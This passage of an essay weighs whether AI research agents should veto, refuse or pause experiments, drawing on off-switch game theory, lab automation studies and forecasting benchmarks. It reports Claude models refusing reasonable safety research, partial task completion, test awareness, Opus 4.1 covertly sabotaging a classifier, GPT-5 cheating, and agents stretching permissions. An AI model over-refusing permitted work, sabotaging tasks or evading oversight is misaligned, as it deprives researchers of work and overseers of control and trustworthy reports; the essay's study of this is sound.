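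The two AISI studies can't show how much of the drop came from the models, because the scenarios and software also changed. Anthropic's own test gives better evidence because it used the same requests for different generations of models. After AISI reported the refusals, Anthropic reproduced them with single requests for help with what it considered reasonable safety research. The Claude 4.5 models refused around 60% of these requests, while Opus 4.6 refused 14%.

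Anthropic had tried to reduce the refusals. It found that the models reacted too strongly to wording common in attempts at misuse, such as a long explanation of why a request was legitimate. None of its employees had reported serious trouble with refusals in everyday work, although they occasionally had to change their prompts slightly.

If every refusal had been a binding veto, the Claude 4.5 models would have ended about 60% of these projects, and Opus 4.6 would have ended 14%. The comparison is rough, since a model might be more careful with a veto if it knew nobody could reverse it. Even so, a laboratory that gave its agents this power in late 2025 would have risked losing a large amount of safety research that its own staff considered reasonable.

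If the newest models hardly ever refuse safety research, they may hardly ever veto it wrongly, and someone who favours the binding veto could argue that this solves the problem. But a low refusal rate on reasonable tasks doesn't show whether a model would refuse an experiment that should not run, since a model that agreed to everything would also score zero.

The speed of the change also weakens the best argument for a binding veto, which is that an agent might resist a reckless manager. Anthropic reduced its models' refusals because it thought they were mistakes, and it was probably right in this case. But a reckless company could use similar methods to remove justified objections, so a veto gives little protection against the people who train the agent.

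In the second study, all four models sometimes completed only part of a task, which may be harder to notice than a refusal. When asked, all four could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use, and Opus 4.7 Preview raised the possibility of a test unusually often without being asked. Low refusal rates in these scenarios may therefore not carry over to a real laboratory.

### Misleading people without meaning to

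An agent with no stake in the result and no unusual values could still mislead people about what the research has shown. Bowkis and colleagues set aside scheming, in which an agent pursues a hidden objective, and argue that even agents that aren't scheming could convince people that a dangerous model is safe.

Bowkis and colleagues start from the fact that researchers can't safely release a powerful model just to see whether it misbehaves. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far it applies to the model they care about. There is no clear standard for doing this well, and people make systematic errors when they try. Bowkis and colleagues call such work a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task".

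People train agents partly by rewarding work that looks right to them, so agents learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, and the mistakes that remain are mostly ones that reviewers miss. Agents also make some errors that would not occur to a person. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test what the researchers are looking for. Agents built on the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so checking one agent's work against another's helps less than it seems to.

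Bowkis and colleagues mainly discuss errors in existing research, but they also say that steering a body of research is hard to supervise. Steering includes judging whether each line of work is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. An agent that cancels experiments makes these same judgements.

The same pressures could affect which experiments an agent fails to finish or report. If reviewers prefer reports with a clear conclusion, the agent might learn to drop experiments that are likely to give messy results, even though nobody told it to. The reviewers would see only the clear reports and go on approving them. The agent could also give up on experiments too early or report only its successes.

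Shared assumptions make the gaps more dangerous. Suppose ten experiments all indicate that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on a single assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. An eleventh experiment that tested the assumption would be worth more than another ten of the same kind, but agents that all took the assumption for granted would think it was an obvious experiment to cancel.

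An agent could pick out the few papers that matter most, so that people have less evidence to combine. Bowkis and colleagues warn that this means trusting the agent's view of what is important. Letting an agent cancel experiments requires the same trust and is harder to undo, because people can still read the papers an agent left out but can't see the results of an experiment that never ran.

This argument is theoretical, and part of it also applies to people. Human judgement about these tasks is flawed, which is why they are hard to supervise, so a person who decides what to cancel will also make mistakes. Researchers also share assumptions, as the physicists who believed in the aether did. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect that agents' errors are more alike and harder to spot than people's, but they don't measure the difference.

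Requiring a person's agreement can help even if people are no better than agents at judging which experiments are worthwhile. Suppose an agent objects to 20% of worthwhile experiments, and a person who reviews its reasons wrongly agrees with half of those objections. The laboratory then loses 10% of its worthwhile experiments instead of 20%. But the person will also overrule some correct objections, so some flawed experiments will run. The benefit disappears if the person accepts whatever the agent recommends, which is more likely when the agent's training has made its reasons sound convincing.

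### Too many experiments to review

People can't review everything their agents do, but they don't have to approve every experiment to keep the power to cancel. If an agent's objection doesn't stop an experiment, anything that nobody looks at runs, within a budget that people have set. Suppose a laboratory's agents run 1,000 experiments a week and object to 5% of them. At five minutes per objection, a person could read all 50 in a little over four hours.

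When there are more designs than the equipment can run, agents can still rank them, while people set the ranking rules and list the tests that must run regardless of rank.

This system wastes some money, because a flawed design keeps running until somebody reads the objection. Keeping control may be worth that waste for an experiment as small as the duplicates one, but it isn't for one that costs a thousand times as much.

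A more serious problem is that people may stop paying attention. Bowkis and colleagues expect large volumes of work to push reviewers into checking quickly and missing more. Anthropic raises a similar concern in its system card for Mythos Preview, quoted in the forum post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*. It writes that more capable models can work well with greater autonomy, "creating a natural incentive for users to oversee them less closely". If a reviewer approves all 50 of an agent's objections in ten minutes, the agent is effectively deciding which experiments to cancel.

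If experiments continue unless a person cancels them, a reviewer who ignores the agent's objections wastes computing time but doesn't lose results. If the objections take effect unless a person steps in, the same neglect lets the agent cancel experiments without review. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having agents regularly condense a large body of research into a few new outputs that people could check more easily. That would leave more time for reading objections, but these outputs could include only what the agents had studied.

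### Refusing a harmful experiment

People can keep the final decision and still accept the moral objection that nobody should force an agent to run an experiment it considers harmful. The agent could refuse and explain why, and a person would then decide whether to change the design, give the experiment to another agent, run it by hand or drop it. The agent would have to leave the design, the data and its notes intact so that someone else could continue.

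Some models already behave this way. In the first AISI study, Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 sometimes offered recommendations but refused to make the changes themselves, leaving that to people at the company. A person who disagreed with the models could still use their advice and do the work.

Open refusal is also much better than bad work passed off as good. In a separate test, Anthropic asked models to write a classifier, a program that flags certain content, for a use they were likely to dislike. Opus 4.1 sabotaged it 0.8% of the time. In one case it chose to write a classifier that would appear to work but produce no meaningful results. Anyone relying on that classifier would have been worse off than if the model had refused. Opus 4.1 could have refused openly, so the test doesn't show that banning refusals causes sabotage.

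The right to refuse protects an agent from having to take part in an experiment, and it means that a person has to choose to go ahead after seeing the objection. If the experiment then causes harm, there is a record of the warning and of who overruled it. A critic might call the right empty because a manager can still hand the experiment to a more compliant agent, but guaranteeing that the experiment stops would give the first agent a veto.

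The rule works worst once an experiment is under way. If the agent carries out each step itself, it can refuse to continue, and the work stops until someone takes over. But a training job keeps running on the cluster after the agent quits, and a strict version of the rule forbids the agent to stop it, even to save a colleague's data.

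## The case for letting agents stop and ask

A third rule lets the agent pause an experiment immediately, but only a person may cancel it. People set the agent's limits beforehand, including which experiments it may run without asking, how much it may spend, and which events call for a pause.

An agent that pauses an experiment has to explain why and leave the work intact, as it would when refusing. It also can't keep pausing the same experiment for the same reason, because an agent that halts a job every time a person restarts it has a veto in practice. If the agent still objects once a person has decided to go ahead, it can refuse to take part.

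### The off-switch game

The argument for asking has a mathematical basis in work on why a robot would let anyone switch it off. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't fetch coffee once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) showed that this reason can disappear if the robot's goal is to do whatever is good for a person and it is unsure what that is.

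In their game, the robot moves first. It can act without giving the person a chance to intervene, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either switches it off or lets it go ahead. The action is worth U to the person, which may be positive or negative, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows U, while the robot knows only how likely each value is. Both receive the same payoff.

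A research agent can act by running an experiment without asking, switch off by cancelling it, or wait by putting it on hold. Suppose the experiment is equally likely to be worth +60, because it answers a useful question, or −40, because a flaw makes it costly and misleading.

| What the agent does | If the experiment is worth +60 | If it is worth −40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs it without asking | 60 | −40 | 10 |
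| Cancels it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Holds it for a person who judges correctly | 60 | 0 | 30 |

The hold is worth 20 more than running the experiment because the person can tell the two cases apart and the agent can't.

Asking helps just as much when the agent is inclined to cancel. If the two values are +40 and −60, running the experiment loses 10 on average, so an agent deciding alone would cancel and get 0. Holding the experiment for a person to decide is worth 20 on average, because the person approves it only when its value is +40. Under a binding veto, each experiment the person approves would have been a false veto.

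Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the robot's incentive to wait by the difference between the value of waiting and the value of its best choice alone:

Δ = E[p(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E is an average over the robot's beliefs, and p(U) is the probability that the person lets an action worth U go ahead. They prove that if the person always chooses correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either good or bad. This follows for the same reason that free information can't make a sensible decision-maker worse off.

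### When the person makes mistakes

People misjudge experiments, and asking them takes time. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever kind of experiment it is, and asking costs k. A good experiment then runs with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so a hold is worth

½ × 60 × (1 − e) − ½ × 40 × e − k = 30 − 50e − k

Running the experiment without asking is worth 10, so asking is better only when 50e + k is below 20. If asking loses no value (k = 0), it is better as long as the person is wrong less than 40% of the time. If the person is wrong 10% of the time, asking is better as long as it loses less than 15. The same condition applies to the experiment worth +40 or −60, although there the agent would cancel if it didn't ask.

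The condition gets much stricter as the agent becomes surer. If it is 90% confident that the experiment is worth +60, running it is worth 50 on average and a hold is worth 54 − 58e − k. Asking is better only if 58e + k is below 4. Even if k is zero, the advice has to be wrong less than about 7% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

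The paper also models a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. This person lets an experiment go ahead with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means worse judgement. With β at 20, the person would wrongly cancel the +60 experiment about 5% of the time and wrongly run the −40 one about 12% of the time. A hold would then be worth about 26, before any deduction for asking.

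If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait becomes

Δ = σ² × E[p′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

The term p′(U) is how quickly the person becomes more willing to approve as U rises, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to ask when it is less certain and the person is more discerning. It has more reason to act on its best guess when that guess is strong, because the expected loss each time the person overrules it is larger.

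A research agent that put every experiment on hold would be easy to control but of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants makes it readier to wait but eventually reduces its value to the person it works for. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes how a robot that is too uncertain defers so often that it is inefficient.

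### What the game takes for granted

The robot in the game has no aims of its own. A language model might pause an experiment because its training rewarded caution, or keep quiet to get credit for finishing. In AISI's simulations, some Claude models refused safety research because they disagreed with its direction, and the game rules out such disagreement. The game explains why an agent that shares people's goals should ask. Experiments such as *ImpossibleBench*, where GPT-5 cheated far less once it could stop and flag the task, test whether existing models do so.

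The person in the game also knows what the experiment is worth, which nobody knows in real research. The researcher may know why the question matters, while the agent has read the code and seen the early data. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each side knows something the other doesn't.

In one example, a person wants an agent to delete some files. Her computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and she knows which. The agent has code that works on only one of the two, and it knows which. The four combinations are equally likely. Running matching code has a payoff of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Old code fails harmlessly on the new system, for a payoff of −1, but new code crashes the old system, for a payoff of −5.

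If the agent always asks and she can't see which code it has, her best policy is to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one. That is worth 1 on average. If the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. An agent that wants exactly what she wants therefore does better by sometimes acting without asking, even though she reasons correctly.

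If the agent can tell her which code it has, she approves whenever the code matches the system, and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make the decision alone.

"Possible design flaw, approve or cancel?" is a poor way for a research agent to ask. To make a hold useful, the agent should include the suspected flaw, the relevant code and whatever data exist. But telling the person a little more does not always make asking more attractive. Garber and colleagues found cases in which the agent defers less under the best joint strategy when limited communication is allowed, because the agent and the person can then divide the work in new ways.

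Both games also end after one decision. A real agent asks again tomorrow, and how often it asks affects how carefully people answer.

### When a measurement destroys the sample

A hold is especially useful when an experiment uses up something irreplaceable. Secondary ion mass spectrometry identifies the atoms in a material by firing ions at its surface and analysing what comes off. The beam wears away the spot it measures, so nobody can measure that spot again.

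The right instrument settings depend on how fast the material wears away, which varies between samples that look alike, so an expert usually sits with the instrument and adjusts it. Measurements can also be queued to run unattended, but then nobody looks at the data until the end. If the instrument develops a fault partway through, the queue can destroy the rest of the sample and produce nothing usable. Cancelling at the first odd reading would save the sample but waste the session, whereas putting the run on hold would save the sample and allow the session to continue.

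In *PACE-SIMS*, Ievlev, Hare and colleagues (2026) let an agent run a commercial SIMS instrument. Before the run, the researcher describes the question and the data quality required, and the agent drafts a plan. A person reviews whether the plan includes the right measurements, and then whether the resulting program is safe to run. In the study, reviewing the plan took twelve exchanges. One correction fixed a movement limit that would have put every sample position out of reach.

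The program then pauses at agreed checkpoints, which in the study came after every measurement. At each checkpoint, the agent must make one of four decisions.

| Decision | When the agent makes it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The data meet the agreed criteria | The next measurement starts unchanged |
| Correct | A quantity falls outside its agreed range because conditions have changed | The agent recalculates the setting by an agreed formula and measures again at a spare spot |
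| Retry once | The data are bad although the settings look right | The agent repeats the measurement at a spare spot with the same settings |
| Hold and escalate | The retry fails, or the agent can't classify the problem | The run waits for a person |

The agent can declare a measurement invalid but can't erase it, and the published data include both the invalid measurements and their replacements. By default, the agent can't stop a run on its own; the operator decides for each run whether to allow it.

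Checkpoints don't suit every experiment. If a researcher heats a sample and measures it at fixed intervals to see how atoms spread, a pause would change the result. Ievlev and colleagues suggest letting such a series finish before the agent assesses it.

#### One day at the instrument

In the test, Claude Opus 5 studied four thin films of tungsten oxide, each with a buried layer rich in a rare form of oxygen. The researchers hid the films' composition from the agent and recorded four predictions in advance. The session lasted 8.1 hours and produced 35 measurements. Of these, 24 were planned measurements of the films, six were for tuning and reference, and five replaced failed measurements.

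The plan was to use one setting for all four tungsten oxide films and get 50 to 60 data points across each. The second film gave 48, the third 66 and the fourth 45, all outside the required range, so the agent adjusted the setting each time and measured again.

The only hold came early. The ion gun's output dropped during a measurement, and the agent retried at a spare spot. The signal there was about 30% too low, so the agent stopped and called the operator, who realigned the gun. The third attempt passed, and work resumed 13 minutes after the end of the measurement that prompted the call.

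The agent correctly ranked the films by how much of the rare oxygen they contained, and all four predictions held. People attended the run for 40 minutes in total, and nobody intervened at the instrument during the last 6.7 hours. But those hours weren't entirely unsupervised, because the event log records two messages from a person, including a handover to "full autonomy" 6 hours and 40 minutes into the run.

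The hold worked well, but one correct hold is little evidence of how often an agent would stop needlessly or miss a fault. An operator was also available to respond. If the gun had failed at two in the morning and nobody had come until eight, the instrument would have stood idle for six hours, long enough for at least 20 measurements, though the films would have survived.

It's also unclear how much the result depended on the agent's judgement. Ievlev and colleagues say that the agent diagnosed the fault, and that a fixed script would have kept repeating bad measurements. But the agent's instructions required a hold after a second failure of the same measurement, and a conventional program could follow that rule. Ievlev and colleagues acknowledge that rules settled most of the decisions, and that 21 of the 35 measurements met every criterion. They have tested the system on only one instrument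 and one material.

### One approval for a whole campaign

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), a Toronto-led team used a different arrangement. A researcher approves a set of measurements once, and software checks every request against that approval. The team gave an agent access to an instrument for liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry (LC-MS), which separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass. The chemists wanted to know which of six oxidants, each at four amounts, produced the most of an organic dye. With four controls, that made 28 small samples, or wells, on one plate.

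People prepared the plate. A researcher approved the campaign's objective, the method, the wells the agent could use and a maximum of 20 injections, each putting one sample through the instrument. The researcher had to switch on agent execution separately. The agent then chose the order of the measurements, interpreted the results and decided which wells to repeat. The longest period without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

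The agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them, or 2.6%. Three repeated an identical call, three requested a well already in the queue, and two tried to create a campaign that already existed. Two clashed with another session's use of the instrument, one came when the queue was full, and one came before the researcher had switched on agent execution. In the last case, the agent posted its request in the shared project room and left it for the researcher, much as it would under a hold.

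All 12 refusals prevented procedural mistakes. The software checks whether the limits allow a measurement and whether the instrument is free, but not whether the experiment is sensible or the chemicals are dangerous. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a hazard assessment before anyone approves the limits.

#### The limit that moved

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new number went directly into the campaign record without going through the approval process.

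The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so the original limit would have been enough. The researcher had the authority to raise it, and nothing went wrong. But the software enforces whatever limit is in the record. If someone can change that limit outside the approval process, a campaign can pass every check even though nobody approved its current form. Liu and colleagues report this as a limitation of their system.

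They also say they haven't tested the emergency stop or a campaign in which a set condition pauses the work until a person decides whether to resume or abort. The study therefore gives evidence about advance approval but hardly any about such pauses.

The agent could also end or abort an approved campaign on its own. This departs from the rule that only a person cancels for good, because ending a campaign early permanently cancels every well not yet measured. Whether that does any harm depends on the question the campaign is meant to answer. Liu and colleagues ran 23 simulated campaigns, in which the agent chose wells and received the data already collected from them. Every campaign with at least eight injections found the best well, but it took at least 12 for every campaign to recover the full ranking of the six oxidants. An agent that stopped after eight might therefore have missed the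 full ranking.

### Too many questions

The main objection to letting agents stop and ask is that they would overwhelm the people who have to answer. Anthropic has about 30,000 agents, so if each paused even one experiment a week to ask a question, people would have to answer about 30,000 questions a week.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) modelled a reviewer who tires. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to some number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to 20%. Turan applied this model to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as deleting files, and used a language model to score how risky each was. The system sent actions above a chosen score to the reviewer and let the rest through.

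With a reviewer who began to tire after 25 reviews, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending every action for review let 57% through. With a reviewer who began to tire after 50, the safest policy sent 72% for review and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% for sending every action.

Turan's simulation involved no people. Turan assumed that reviewers tire, and acknowledges that the main result follows from that assumption. The actions were deliberately hard to judge, and Turan alone assigned the correct labels, so the percentages don't apply to a laboratory. The model is mainly useful for showing that each unnecessary question makes later answers worse.

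The same fatigue curve applies to the worked case if tiredness causes both kinds of mistake equally. Even if asking took no time, the agent would benefit from advice only while the reviewer is wrong less than 40% of the time. A reviewer who stays fresh for 25 questions reaches that error rate at question 45. From then on, the agent would do better to run the remaining experiments without asking.

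Asking is also a burden when people don't examine what they approve. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) describes a game related to the earlier off-switch game, with one penalty whenever the agent asks and another if the person examines the proposal. A person who approves everything at a glance still incurs the first penalty and gains nothing from being asked.

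Some evidence of this comes from people who use coding agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that users' review of the agent's actions contributed to 105. In 80, the user had told the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the request for approval didn't explain what the command would do. The reports cover only problems, so they don't show how often reviewing an action prevented damage.

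Users don't always become less attentive with experience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. Interrupting requires someone to be watching, though, so it helps less with a job that runs overnight.

A laboratory also needs a rule for holds that nobody answers. In the worked case, if a person judges correctly but answers only half the holds, and the unanswered experiments never run, asking is worth 15. That still exceeds the 10 from running everything, but asking becomes the worse choice if the person answers fewer than one hold in three. The laboratory could instead let an unanswered experiment start after a deadline. That suits cheap computer experiments that an agent could later repeat. If a run would use up a sample,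 or the agent has seen signs of harm, the experiment should stay on hold. The agent should not treat silence as permission to cancel in either case.

### Approving campaigns in advance

Supporters of the hold can reply that a person can approve a whole campaign instead of each experiment, and the agent then asks only when something falls outside it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) similarly recommends that software agents in general do routine work within declared limits, and that people review only the cases where their judgement would change the outcome.

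Approving measurements in groups can save people a lot of time. At five minutes each, approving 1,000 measurements a week one at a time would take 83 hours. Grouped into campaigns of 35, they would need 29 approvals, which would take about 14.5 hours at half an hour each, roughly the time that planning took in the SIMS study. If each campaign also produced one hold, as the SIMS campaign did, people would have 29 questions a week to answer. One run is a very weak basis for that estimate, but even several times as many questions would be manageable.

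A longer review can also catch more errors. In the SIMS study, discussing the plan revealed errors that someone approving measurements one by one would probably have missed. For example, the planned order of measurements could have led to a change of settings partway through a set meant for comparison.

#### Where advance approval falls short

An approved campaign usually limits what an agent may do, but not what it may leave out. The LC-MS approval listed the wells that the agent could measure and allowed at most 20 injections. An agent could have used all 20 on three of the six oxidants without breaking any limit, but nobody had agreed to that comparison. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes this problem in agents generally, where the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself.

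A partial remedy is to approve a minimum as well, such as at least two measurements for every oxidant, and to require a hold before the agent drops below it. Automated checks could enforce this rule, but a person has to know in advance which comparisons matter, and that is easier for a plate of 28 wells than for an open-ended project.

The size of a budget can also change how an agent works. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the agent usually found the best well at about its seventh injection. In the only campaign with enough injections to measure every well, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well at its 21st. One campaign isn't much evidence, but a person who approves a generous budget to avoid further questions may also be changing how the agent searches.

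Advance approval works best when people know what the experiments will be, and in research they often don't. A surprising result can make the rest of a campaign pointless or suggest a better one. The SIMS plan was wrong about the settings, but this did no harm because it included a formula for correcting them. If the surprise had called for a different question, no formula would have helped, and the agent would have had to carry on with an outdated plan, interpret its limits loosely or ask for a new approval. The more often research changes direction, the closer the laboratory gets to approving experiments one at a time again.

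Agents could stretch the limits people set for them. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the task called for. One practitioner had refused several requests, but the agent tried another approach each time, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it was respecting the intended boundary. Similarly, if a person cancelled a research agent's experiment, the agent could propose a slightly different version.

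Even a campaign with well-drawn limits relies on the agent to notice when something has gone wrong. *The Oversight Game* (2025), another descendant of the off-switch game, makes this reliance explicit by having the agent choose whether to proceed or ask. If it proceeds, the person can't intervene. In a laboratory, a person can usually intervene but may have no reason to. If an agent sees nothing wrong with a flawed experiment that falls within the approved limits, it won't ask, and the experiment will run.

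## Can an agent recognise a bad experiment before running it?

Objections, holds and vetoes all depend on the agent noticing a flaw in an experiment's design. Current models predict the results of small machine-learning experiments better than chance, but they are often wrong. Whether they are accurate enough to be given a veto depends on what a run costs and how valuable a sound result would be. Predicting a result is also a different skill from noticing that a design can't answer the research question.

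### When a veto pays

Call a design flawed if it can't answer its question. Suppose an agent checks every design before it runs and rejects those it thinks are flawed. Let q be the share of designs that are flawed, s the share of flawed designs that the agent rejects, and f the share of sound designs that it rejects. Checking a design costs k, a run costs c, and a sound result is worth V. A flawed design produces nothing of value.

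| Design | Agent's decision | Share of all designs | Change compared with running everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Rejects it | q·s | Saves c |
| Flawed | Lets it run | q·(1 − s) | None |
| Sound | Rejects it | (1 − q)·f | Loses V − c |
| Sound | Lets it run | (1 − q)·(1 − f) | None |

A false veto loses V − c rather than V, because the agent still saves the cost of the run. Multiplying each change by its share, adding them up and subtracting the cost of the check gives the average gain per design:

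q·s·c − (1 − q)·f·(V − c) − k

Suppose 40% of designs are flawed (q = 0.4), the agent rejects 70% of the flawed designs (s = 0.7) and 20% of the sound ones (f = 0.2), and each run costs 100. Rejecting flawed designs then saves an average of 28 per proposed design. If a sound result is worth 250, rejecting sound designs loses 0.12 × (250 − 100) = 18, so the net gain is 10 − k. If a sound result is worth 500, the loss rises to 0.12 × (500 − 100) = 48, and the laboratory is worse off by 20 + k.

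Ignoring the cost of the check, this agent breaks even when a sound result is worth about 333, a little over three times the cost of the run. The checker therefore helps with routine experiments but does harm when a sound result is worth much more than the run. At V = 500, even an agent that caught every flawed design would save only 40 and lose 48 by rejecting sound ones. Rejecting fewer sound designs would help more. With s still at 0.7, the agent would break even at that value if f fell to about 12%.

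The check also becomes less useful as the designs improve. If only one design in ten is flawed, the agent saves 7 per design and loses 27 even at the lower value of 250.

Some of the assumptions understate the value of the veto. A flawed experiment can mislead people as well as waste money. If each one caused a further loss of 100, the vetoes would save 56 instead of 28, and the agent would gain 8 − k even at V = 500. Other assumptions overstate the veto's value. V has to be the value of the sound designs that the agent rejects, which may be higher than average if it tends to reject unusual designs.

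A hold would reduce the loss. If a person restored half of the sound designs the agent stopped and none of the flawed ones, the laboratory would gain 4 at V = 500, before paying for the check and the person's time.

To decide whether to veto a single design, the agent needs to estimate the probability p that it is flawed. If a run costs c and a sound result is worth V, running the design is worth (1 − p)·V − c on average, so a veto makes sense only when p is above 1 − c/V. If a run costs 100, the agent should be more than 60% sure of a flaw before vetoing when a sound result is worth 250, and more than 95% sure when it is worth 2,000.

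### A forecast can be right about a flawed experiment

In the duplicates experiment, a model might correctly predict that removing duplicates will lower the score by two points, yet miss the difference in training that makes such a drop impossible to interpret. Another model might correctly predict that a well-designed comparison will show no difference. That would be a poor reason to veto the comparison, because the laboratory may need that null result, and vetoes based on expected results can bias the findings.

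The q, s and f in the veto formula describe flaws, so a forecaster's accuracy can't simply replace them. Forecasts matter more when an agent is searching for the highest score and an idea that doesn't raise it has little value, since such an idea could reasonably count as flawed.

### Picking the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of two competing ideas from the same published paper and asked which would win on more benchmarks. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one idea had appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended, so that model couldn't have remembered the result.

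Without special training, GPT-4.1 was correct about 52% of the time, even when it could read summaries of related papers. Other leading models of the time, such as o3, did about as well. After Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 other pairs, it was correct 77% of the time.

Each model answered twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and if its choice changed, the answer counted as wrong. Tossing a coin each time would have scored 25%, so 52% may reflect some real knowledge.

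The comparison with people was much smaller. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 experts, five for each of five topics, and gave them 45 pairs about language models. A majority vote of the five experts was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). Choosing the best expert on each topic with hindsight raised the human score to 60%, two pairs behind the system. The experts spent about nine minutes on each prediction, probably less than they would spend judging an expensive experiment of their own. The system scored 63.6% on ideas from unpublished projects, well below its 77% on published ones.

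This study measures which idea scores higher. It can't show whether a model would notice an unfair comparison, because the people who checked the test set corrected or removed the pairs whose results weren't comparable.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) showed that a much smaller model could learn a similar task. The model was given pairs of ideas, from a set of 11,488 collected from public leaderboards, and had to predict which idea would do better on a particular benchmark. After training, the eight-billion-parameter model was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without the training. A version that also gave its reasons was right 71.35% of the time, which is probably the more relevant figure for an agent that has to justify a veto or a hold.

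Mule and colleagues also measured only which idea scores higher, and they left out the closest pairs. The two scores in every pair differed by at least about 0.8 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores on that benchmark varied. Agents in real projects often have to choose between ideas that would do almost equally well, so their accuracy would probably be lower, although a wrong choice would also matter less.

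### Predicting how much an idea will help

To decide whether an experiment is worth its cost, an agent needs to know which idea is better and how much it would improve the result. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues tested in October 2026 whether LLMs can predict this, using 288 ideas for eight machine-learning tasks, such as identifying dog breeds and estimating taxi fares.

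Bansal and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 for ideas to change a working program of middling quality. Half the time they asked for a change that would improve the score, and half the time for a plausible change that would worsen it. Each model then wrote and ran the code for its own ideas. Five models, including those three, saw the task, the current program and its score, the idea and the code change, and predicted the new score. Excluding failed runs and unusable predictions left 269 ideas to analyse.

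| Model | R² | Right about whether the score rose or fell | Gain from its favourite idea, as a share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

R² measures how closely the predictions follow the results, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect straight line. The last column is calculated by assuming that the gains follow a bell curve and measuring them from the average idea, so a model that chose at random would get 0%. The simplest baseline for predicting the direction of the change is to give the same answer every time. About 43% of the ideas improved the score, so always answering "worse" would have been right at most 57% of the time.

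Accuracy varied widely between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another. A laboratory that tested its agent on one type of experiment would therefore learn little about how well the agent would judge another type.

All five models underestimated large changes. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average. Such cautious predictions are reasonable when information is incomplete, and they do no harm if an agent only uses them to rank ideas. But an agent that required a predicted gain of 1.5 standard deviations before running an experiment would typically reject an idea that would have gained 2.

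Models were asked for changes that would make the score worse, and the share that improved it instead gives a rough sense of how many good ideas an agent might veto. That share was 15% for both Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and 27% for Kimi K3. GPT-6 Astra, for example, proposed a tenfold increase in a setting that discourages extreme values in a model. The change improved the dog-breed score by one standard deviation, though Opus 5.5 had predicted a fall of 1.29.

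Bansal and colleagues found no evidence that models are too generous to their own ideas. On average, models were 0.01 standard deviations more optimistic about their own ideas than other models were, which is well within the noise. Opus 5.5 made clearly better predictions when given the code and a description of the data than when given the idea alone. That is a reason to delay a veto until the agent has written the code but not yet started the expensive run.

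The study measures how well models predict an experiment's score, which is different from finding a flaw in the experiment. In one example, the task was to predict which online requests for a free pizza would succeed. Fable 5.1 suggested adding a column with the giver's username, if known. This improved the score by 2.75 standard deviations, close to the 2.96 that Opus 5.5 predicted. But a request presumably has a giver only if somebody gave the pizza, so the column would reveal part of the answer. The experiment would be worthless as a test of whether a program can predict generosity, yet an agent that forecast scores more accurately would be more likely to run it.

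Each idea had only one run, so some of the measured changes may be due to chance. The tasks were also small, with a limit of 15 minutes per run, and the results of training a large language model could be harder to predict.

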